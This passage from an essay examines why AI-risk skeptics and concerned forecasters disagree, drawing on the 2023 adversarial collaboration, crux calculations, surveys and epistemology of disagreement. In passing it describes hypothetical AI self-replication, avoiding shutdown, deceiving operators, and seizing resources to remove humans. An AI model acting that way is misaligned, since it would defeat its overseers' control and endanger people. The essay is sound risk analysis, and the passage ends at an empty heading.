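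There was no comparison group of similar people who followed the news for the same two months without joining the project, so nobody knows how far the estimates would have moved without the project.

The skeptics' final estimates also ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a spread of 43 decibans, which is nearly twice the gap between the two groups' medians. An argument that one skeptic found decisive could therefore be irrelevant to another.

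### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the long run, and deeper differences in worldview.

The researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side to test how well the skeptical and concerned participants understood each other. The skeptics' main arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories about AI risk deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants listed much the same points when they summarised the skeptical case. The skeptics correctly reported the other side's arguments that AI is progressing fast, that nobody knows how to align it with human goals, and that competition makes developers careless.

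A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the project pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This is the reverse of the skeptics' argument that many things would have to go wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that a lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can list an argument without understanding why someone finds it convincing, and some participants said the other group had misunderstood them. But the median skeptic spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, so a simple lack of time is no longer a good explanation.

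### How much is a crux worth?

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do by 2030, the answers to some questions should bring their views much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to look for such questions.

The value of information measures how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer to a crux. It uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let U be an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and C the event in the crux. Then:

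value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(r, p) = r × log(r/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

If r is the right probability, D is the average improvement in score from forecasting r instead of p.

One crux concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One concerned participant, under the alias Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of such a finding at 31.5%. Yael's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% if the finding occurred and fall to 19.4% if it didn't.

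With base-ten logarithms, D is 0.0066 for the rise and 0.0016 for the fall, so the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or 0.0032. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.234 to Yael, which is the maximum. The METR question is worth about 1.35% of that.

A question has no value to someone whose estimate of the risk would be the same whatever the answer. The data the Forecasting Research Institute published with the study include the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but would stay at 3% whether or not one happened.

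The other measure, the value of discrimination, is the expected fall in disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is D(p, q) + D(q, p), where p and q are their estimates of the risk. This simplifies to:

disagreement = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

Value of discrimination accounts for the gap in both percentage points and log-odds. Crux questions with a positive value are called convergent, and those with a negative value, which would push people further apart, are called divergent.

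Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.20%, 22.7 percentage points below Yael's estimate. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to 0.22% if it happened and lower it to 0.196% if it didn't. The gap between Blake and Yael would grow to about 30.3 points if METR reported these abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't. The researchers combined the pair's probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%.

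On this basis, the answer would reduce Blake and Yael's disagreement on the combined measure by 5.35% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, but averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points. The gap in log-odds would shrink by less than 2%.

Even this small fall depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, the two possible estimates average 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, which is Yael's starting estimate. Any coherent forecaster's possible estimates average to the starting estimate in this way. If Blake had also given the finding a 31.5% chance, the expected gap in percentage points would not have shrunk.

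In an ideal convergent crux, people disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about how it would affect the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives the explosion a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the explosion happened would remove about 99% of their disagreement. None of the real questions would remove nearly as much for the typical pair.

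### What the groups expected by 2030

Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, counting its quick and longer versions together. The next most frequent choice was best for only seven.

The median skeptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their estimate of AI risk from 25% to about 23% if it didn't. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned group becoming a little less worried if the finding hasn't happened by 2030.

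Some concerned participants would draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. Ume, who put the risk at 60%, would lower that estimate to 3% if METR reported these abilities. Ume reasoned that researchers would be unlikely to let a powerful system operate in a setting open enough to demonstrate them, and that a system that did so without causing disaster would probably be aligned with human goals.

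The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change, so small expected changes are not a sign of stubbornness. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the questions they examined don't explain most of the disagreement. They didn't ask how people would react if several events happened together, and better questions may exist. But many popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group wouldn't change their view of the risk on learning whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year to 2030, or whether the government required tests of AI systems before their release.

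One of the four longer questions was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic gave it 2%. Every skeptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference.

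Two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, disagreed about whether such growth would be evidence for or against catastrophe. Vincent put the risk of catastrophe at 60% with the growth and 13.9% without it, because AI that could transform the economy would have much in common with AI that could destroy humanity. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she took the growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful systems. In Bayesian terms, the growth would multiply Vincent's odds of catastrophe by 3.5 and divide Stella's by 11.

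These conditional forecasts may not be reliable. One question asked participants what they would estimate the risk to be if AI caused two disasters, the later one larger. The median concerned participant's answer was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so the same kind of event would raise concern in one version and lower it in the other.

Participants also reacted to real events differently from how they said they would. Concerned participants often expected policy changes to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates substantially that spring when policymakers began to pay attention. These participants seem to have changed their minds more than their earlier answers required, whereas Tetlock's political experts tended to change theirs less.

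### Whose change of mind would matter

Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say their estimates of the risk had halved. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more.

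The table gives the median value of information for each group, as a percentage of the maximum possible:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |

If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all. Gus, one of the skeptics, wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me."

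The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. For the median pair, a concerned participant at 30% and a skeptic close to zero, the answer would widen the gap to about 33 points on average. Both thought the researchers were likely to keep their estimates, in which case the concerned participant would become more worried and the skeptic wouldn't change their estimate.

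Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for why peers matter. People may defer to their social or intellectual circle, or they may expect that people they trust would change their minds only if surprising new information had come to light. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

The ranking for the skeptics is also uncertain. The researchers discarded four sets of answers to the question about superforecasters as incoherent or implausible, more than for any other question. They also repeatedly drew new samples of 11 from the skeptical group to see how much the rankings depended on chance. The question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of these samples, but the order of most of the others was largely due to chance. The ranking of the concerned group's question about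 alignment researchers was more secure.

### A thousand years instead of 77

The groups came much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms included AI-caused extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being that would lead people in the median country to rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap in points | Gap in decibans |
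|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 23 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 17 |
| Wider set of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 8 |
| Wider set of harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 2 |

Including less extreme harms narrows the gap greatly in log-odds, but not in percentage points. Looking further ahead narrows it on both scales. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger to come before 2100. Their median chance of one of these harms was 3% between 2100 and 2200, and 1% between 2200 and 3023. The skeptics' medians for those periods were 12% and 20%.

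The groups' agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence that they share a view of AI and disagree mostly about timing. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such a long period, and many participants said their long-range forecasts were highly speculative. A skeptic who gives a 20% chance of disaster between 2200 and 3023 may only be expressing ignorance about the distant future.

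Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, so their disagreement about timing was not simply about when powerful AI would arrive. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptical group's was 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

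In their comments and follow-up interviews, skeptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Important tasks might still need people even if AI could do 95% of them, much as self-driving cars still struggled with unusual situations. Robots might improve more slowly than software, which would limit AI's power over the physical world. Societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

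The groups also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic about 0.02%. Concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to seize resources and remove people who might interfere. Skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good evidence that it was likely, since an AI might be indifferent to humans, or cooperation might be easier for it than violence.

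### What needs explaining, extinction or survival?

Rosenberg and colleagues attributed many of these disputes to different assumptions about how the world works. Skeptics tended to start from the slow pace of most change and humanity's long record of survival. Concerned participants started from the fate of many other species, such as large mammals, after more intelligent humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was extinction or continued survival alongside smarter machines.

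Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". In default-success reasoning, if extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. In default-failure reasoning, if survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a risk of 23%. These invented numbers produce estimates close to the two groups' medians, although 95% may sound more reassuring than 25%. Which calculation applies depends on what would happen if nobody intervened, and multiplication can't settle that.

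Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than skeptics did. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned participants trusted such arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only on AI, they might be making an exception for a conclusion they already held.

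Another reader suggested that concern about AI requires long arguments, because anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why history is a poor guide, while someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to history. A preference for long arguments could then be a result of worrying about AI rather than a cause. A third reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they are necessary, and that the argument for AI risk is weakened by its failure to persuade people with good forecasting records.

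Rosenberg and colleagues propose testing these explanations by asking the same people to judge long theoretical arguments about subjects unrelated to AI, but their own study didn't include this test. They reason that if the groups disagreed only about facts, new facts should have changed their minds. But they acknowledge that two months of discussion supplied few new facts about how AI will turn out, so the lack of movement in the groups' views is not strong evidence for a clash of worldviews.

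### Agreement between two later camps

More recently, supporters of two widely read publications from April 2025 held an exchange. *AI 2027* is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities, who expect AI to change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did.

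The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, says in *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* that members of the two camps debated each other three times. The piece replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* and disputes six of its claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it without aligning it. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed why a middle ground was hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

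In November 2025, the two sides nevertheless published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, 2025). They agreed that AI could have an economic impact comparable to the internet's and might still fail at routine real-world tasks in 2029. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe. Both sides supported openness from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to follow AI progress. They opposed letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring.

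In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also look for shared strategy rather than shared forecasts. They argue that the benefits of AI depend on people keeping meaningful control over their lives and on enough stability between rival powers to make that possible.

People can agree on such measures and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe. The joint statement begins by restating how differently its authors expect AI to develop, so it is not evidence that their forecasts converged. The 2023 participants showed a similar pattern. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to them in the same way.

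## Does the remaining gap come from information, assumptions or social influence?

Two months of argument in 2023 narrowed the gap in log-odds between the concerned and skeptical groups by only 8%. If the groups disagree because they have different information, sharing it should narrow the gap. If they start from different assumptions, the gap should persist among people who know the same facts and arguments. If social influence explains the gap, people's forecasts should move with their peers' forecasts even when they learn nothing new about AI.

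### Do skeptics lack information?

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, seems to support the view that the remaining gap comes from information. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

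The correlation is weak (−0.23) and corresponds to about 5% of the variance in opinions. The seven or so safety researchers in the sample could produce most of it, because they are much more worried than the other respondents and know the terms. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and the standard deviation was 1.2 points, the correlation would be about −0.18 even if knowledge made no difference among the other respondents.

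Concern may also lead to familiarity. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe is more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than someone who finds the idea silly. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about some machine-learning concepts, but this doesn't show that teaching them those concepts would reduce their concern.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a similar pattern in a much larger sample. The median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. The difference is under three decibans, less than a third of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

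Field also ran an experiment, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about powerful technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about technologies other than AI, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

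The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation that people responded similarly to such different texts because their worldviews are firm. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the survey would have had a good chance of detecting a text's effect only if the text shifted opinion by about 0.6 points more than the WIRED article did. A better argument also may not count as information for someone who wants observations. One respondent dismissed the reading with the comment "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

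Small shifts after reading can also be hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which members of the American public each read one of eleven arguments about AI. Afterwards, 20% raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. One argument was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, yet people found it more compelling than most of the real ones. In a small earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

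Longer conversations may have more effect on beliefs. In early 2022, one interviewer discussed arguments for AI risk with 97 machine-learning researchers. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. But the effect was self-reported, and there was no comparison group.

### An hour with the arguments

The Harvard event in March 2026 lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

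*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, or about one deciban. The changes depended on how much people said they had already known about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
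|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in the last row could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern fits people following evidence, because an argument someone has already considered should not change their estimate again. But people who had stopped listening to arguments would also keep their estimates.

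The estimates before the event fit the information explanation less well. If learning about AI risk made people worried, the attendees who knew most should have started with the highest estimates, but familiarity was not significantly related to initial estimates. Sharing arguments then created a gap, with people who had known less giving higher estimates afterwards than people who already knew the subject.

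The attendees had all chosen to hear a talk about a book with an alarming title, so well-informed skeptics may have stayed away. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. They rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so those who had just changed their minds might have judged that they had known little before.

Information can therefore explain some of the difference between newcomers and people who know the arguments. It is a poor explanation for the gap that remained after the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration, in which the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the subject. The remaining possibility is that some knowledge is hard to pass on. A researcher who has trained hundreds of AI models may have a sense of how they fail that he or she can't convey in a forum post.

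### Two starting points and a long argument

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants compared AI to the arrival of a more capable species. These starting points lead to very different estimates of extinction risk. Under a rule proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has never happened in n trials has a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next century would be 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. Someone who starts from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived might say 50%.

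Suppose a forecaster gives the second comparison a weight of w and the first the rest:

estimate = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 0.03%

A weight of 40% gives an estimate of 20%, the concerned group's final median. The skeptics' 0.12% requires a weight of less than 1 in 500.

Experience so far does little to show which weight is right. Both comparisons predict that humanity will survive at least until AI surpasses it, so years of AI progress without a catastrophe are about as likely under one as under the other (a Bayes factor close to 1). Well-informed people could therefore disagree for a long time without ignoring any evidence.

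The calculation also applies to the dispute over long theoretical arguments, which the concerned group trusted more than the skeptics did. Someone who thinks that only one such argument in twenty is right would still put the risk at about 2.5%. Only extreme distrust of theory in general could lower the estimate to 0.12%, so the skeptics must also have had objections to this particular theory, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

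People may learn from their school how far to trust long arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that academic philosophy makes people wary of such arguments, because it is full of plausible ones that fail to convince other philosophers. Users of the forum LessWrong also take arguments seriously, but they have reached agreement on some big questions, which may have made them more optimistic about argument. The commenter accepted that these users might simply have similar personalities. The institute also noticed possible personality differences between its participants. Skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences.

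### What podcast guests disagree about

If people disagree because of their assumptions, their arguments should conflict over how AI will develop and what effects it will have, rather than over current facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for such conflicts in almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, often about AI.

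The researchers used language models to summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI and to break the summaries into conclusions and premises. At each stage, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added unstated premises that a guest seemed to rely on.

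On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then looked for incompatible premises. A conflict counted as a root disagreement if it didn't depend on another conflict.

For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks developers can manage the risks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. In the models' analysis, their arguments conflicted on seven points, but four of those conflicts would disappear if the two agreed on one root question, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two root questions were whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether past success in countering dangerous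 technology means much when there is no second chance.

The table compares root disagreements about existential risk with the premises in the same arguments:

| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions made up the rest. Facts were only about half as common among root disagreements as among premises, while forecasts were more than twice as common. These differences are too large to be explained by chance in which conclusions were chosen.

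This fits the assumptions explanation, but the method would miss an important kind of difference in information because it counts a factual disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims. If one guest knows about an experiment in which an AI deceived its operators and another has never heard of it, they don't contradict each other about the experiment. If they disagree about whether AI will deceive people, the models would record that as a conflict over a forecast or a cause. Speakers also tend to support their arguments with facts that few people dispute.

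The study has other weaknesses. It covers the guests of one podcast, and about three quarters of the conclusions in the full collection relied on at least one premise that the models had inferred. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries that language models had written. The researchers had also revised their instructions to the models after an earlier check that used the same 30 summaries. The students didn't check the later step of finding and classifying disagreements.

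The podcast also provides a rough test of whether worried people rely on longer arguments. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. Koçak and colleagues also found that the two sides used a similar mix of premise types within each topic. A premise count doesn't distinguish a chain of dependent steps from several separate reasons, but these results give little support to the idea that the two sides reason very differently.

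### Deference and conformity

In the 2023 collaboration, each group expected to learn most from whether people like its own members changed their minds. Someone might follow their peers because they trust their judgement or because they want to fit in. Suppose Omar lowers his estimate of AI risk after a respected colleague does. If he assumes that the colleague has found a good argument, he should return to his old estimate if he learns that the colleague misread a graph. If he lowers it to avoid standing out, the colleague's mistake won't matter to him, and he might also give a different number in an anonymous survey.

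A survey from October 2022 provides direct evidence of deference among people concerned about AI. In it, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said whose views they relied on most about when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as common as any other answer. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they had no view of their own.

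When people don't say whom they defer to, others can count the same opinion more than once. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20%. Bea would say 5% on her own but says 10% out of respect for Ann. If Cal treats 20% and 10% as separate opinions, he counts part of Ann's view twice. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends that people name those they rely on, and suggests that this would help discussions of catastrophic risk too. In a footnote to *Broad timelines*, one forecaster reports giving probabilities closer to their personal view to avoid "deference cascades", but finds that view hard to separate from other people's after talking to so many of them.

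Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, identify four routes by which ideas spread among people who work on AI safety: career advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to an abstract from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), members of this community work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture.

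The same routes could spread a sound argument or a fashionable mistake. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety researchers influence one another more than superforecasters do.

Estimates vary widely both among people who work on AI risk and among the skeptics, which is evidence against strong conformity. If either community punished dissent severely, its members' estimates would probably fall in a narrower range. Pressure to conform could still affect what people say in public, or whether they feel comfortable with an estimate above or below 1%.

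### Jobs, money and self-image

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many AI safety researchers in the San Francisco area have friends and partners at the same organisations. A small circle of donors pays for much of the field's research and training. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Someone whose salary depends on such grants has a reason not to conclude that the risk is negligible.

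People who build AI have an incentive to play down its risks. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. This suggests that financial interests don't strongly affect private opinions, since researchers in industry would otherwise be less worried. Guests from industry were less often pessimistic on the podcast, although that result covers every AI topic and the guests included entrepreneurs with companies to promote. The difference may arise because incentives affect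 what people say in public more than what they write in a survey.

Superforecasters have no obvious financial stake in low estimates. The commenter who compared LessWrong with philosophy argued that the two camps' incentives are unequal because AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. But a forecaster known for resisting hype may enjoy that reputation. Nobody has measured how much either motive affects the estimates, and having a motive to believe a conclusion doesn't show that it is false.

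### If you had joined the other school

The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about how much his outlook depended on where he had studied. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he recalled choosing Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. Oxford philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. Their contemporaries at Harvard mostly rejected it. Both groups had good arguments, but Cohen suspected that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford was no reason to believe the distinction was sound.

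Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose Priya joined an AI safety group at university and now puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, while Leo joined a forecasting club that met on the same evening and puts it at 0.1%. Each suspects that they would hold the other's view if they had joined the other group. Should that make them less confident?

Roger White argues in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that discoveries of this kind usually add little to the more familiar problem that capable people disagree. Priya already knew that many good forecasters put the risk far below 25%. Her choice of room doesn't help her decide how reliable they are. White seems right about Priya's own history, but she should care about the history of other people's opinions, because colleagues who all learned from one teacher give her little independent support.

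Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) argues for a more general rule that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the reasoning in dispute. Lacking independent proof that they are reliable isn't enough to require revision, because few beliefs would survive that standard.

Under this test, Priya can't dismiss Leo's camp by saying it underestimates AI, since that is what they disagree about. She has independent reasons to doubt her own view, such as the poor record of long arguments about the future. Leo has reasons to doubt his too, because superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and counting past cases works badly for events without precedent. Neither camp has a record of accurate forecasts about extinction, but on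 Vavova's view that alone doesn't require either to revise. Priya and Leo can use the test to decide which reasons to consider, but not to work out how many decibans to move.

In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield argues that whether Priya and Leo can keep their estimates depends on whether the evidence allows more than one reasonable opinion. If it does, they may have acquired different but reasonable standards for judging evidence. Learning where those standards came from gives neither of them a reason to think they misapplied them, so both can keep their estimates. If the evidence supports only one opinion, learning that an accident shaped their views should make them suspect that they reasoned badly.

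Reasonable people seem able to differ over whether to put humanity's long survival or the fate of other species first, but not over every part of the AI dispute. For example, nobody can reasonably give a specific route to disaster a higher probability than disaster by any route, and someone who picked up that habit from their school of thought should correct it. White rejects the permissive view altogether. He argues that if the evidence really allowed either opinion, Priya might as well take a pill that gave her one of the two at random. Schoenfield can reply that Priya's standards, unlike the pill, seem to her to lead to the truth, but Leo can say the same about his.

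### When disagreement should be impossible

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people can't disagree about the probability of an event if they have the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for it. This holds even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

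Suppose Nora and Sam both start with a 1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1:99. Nora has seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 10, so she says 9.2%. Sam has seen independent evidence with a Bayes factor of 1/5, so he says 0.2%. Each knows the other's prior, so each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the stated probability alone. The combined Bayes factor is 10 × 1/5 = 2, so both move to odds of 2:99, or 2%. In more complicated cases, they might need to exchange probabilities several times.

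This fails if their priors differ. Ruth and Tom started at 10% and 0.1%, so the same combined evidence would bring them to 18% and 0.2%. However many times they exchanged these numbers, neither would have a reason to change their estimate.

The two AI camps saw each other's forecasts, argued about them, and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. The camps may have had different priors, as their starting points suggest. But the theorem also requires each side to trust the other to report honestly and update correctly, and few people update perfectly. A skeptic who, like Gus, finds alignment researchers' way of thinking foreign has little reason to give their estimates as much weight as a trusted colleague's. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether the camps disagree because of their assumptions or because they distrust each other's reasoning.

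The economist Robin Hanson connected different priors to Cohen's worry in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), which argues that rational people who agree about where their priors came from should have the same priors. If Priya believes that her choice of room set her prior, and that this choice had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, she has no reason to prefer her prior to Leo's. To keep it, she must think that the process that produced it was a better guide to the risk than the process that produced Leo's.

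Each camp can make such a case. Priya can say that people formed the AI safety community because they examined the danger early and found the arguments strong. Leo can say that forecasting tournaments select people whose starting assumptions have led to accurate forecasts. Both claims are partly about history, so they are easier to check than a forecast for 2100. A good place to start would be records of what people believed before they joined a school and what changed their minds.

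## Have events since 2022 brought the groups closer?

The superforecasters and experts who argued about AI in 2022 have since watched the same four years of progress. If both groups follow evidence, the group that gave higher probabilities to what happened should have gained credibility, and the group that was more surprised should have revised its forecasts further. They could still disagree, just as Ruth and Tom stayed about twenty decibans apart after reading about the same experiment. We can measure the gain in credibility with a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened.

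### Thirty-eight resolved questions

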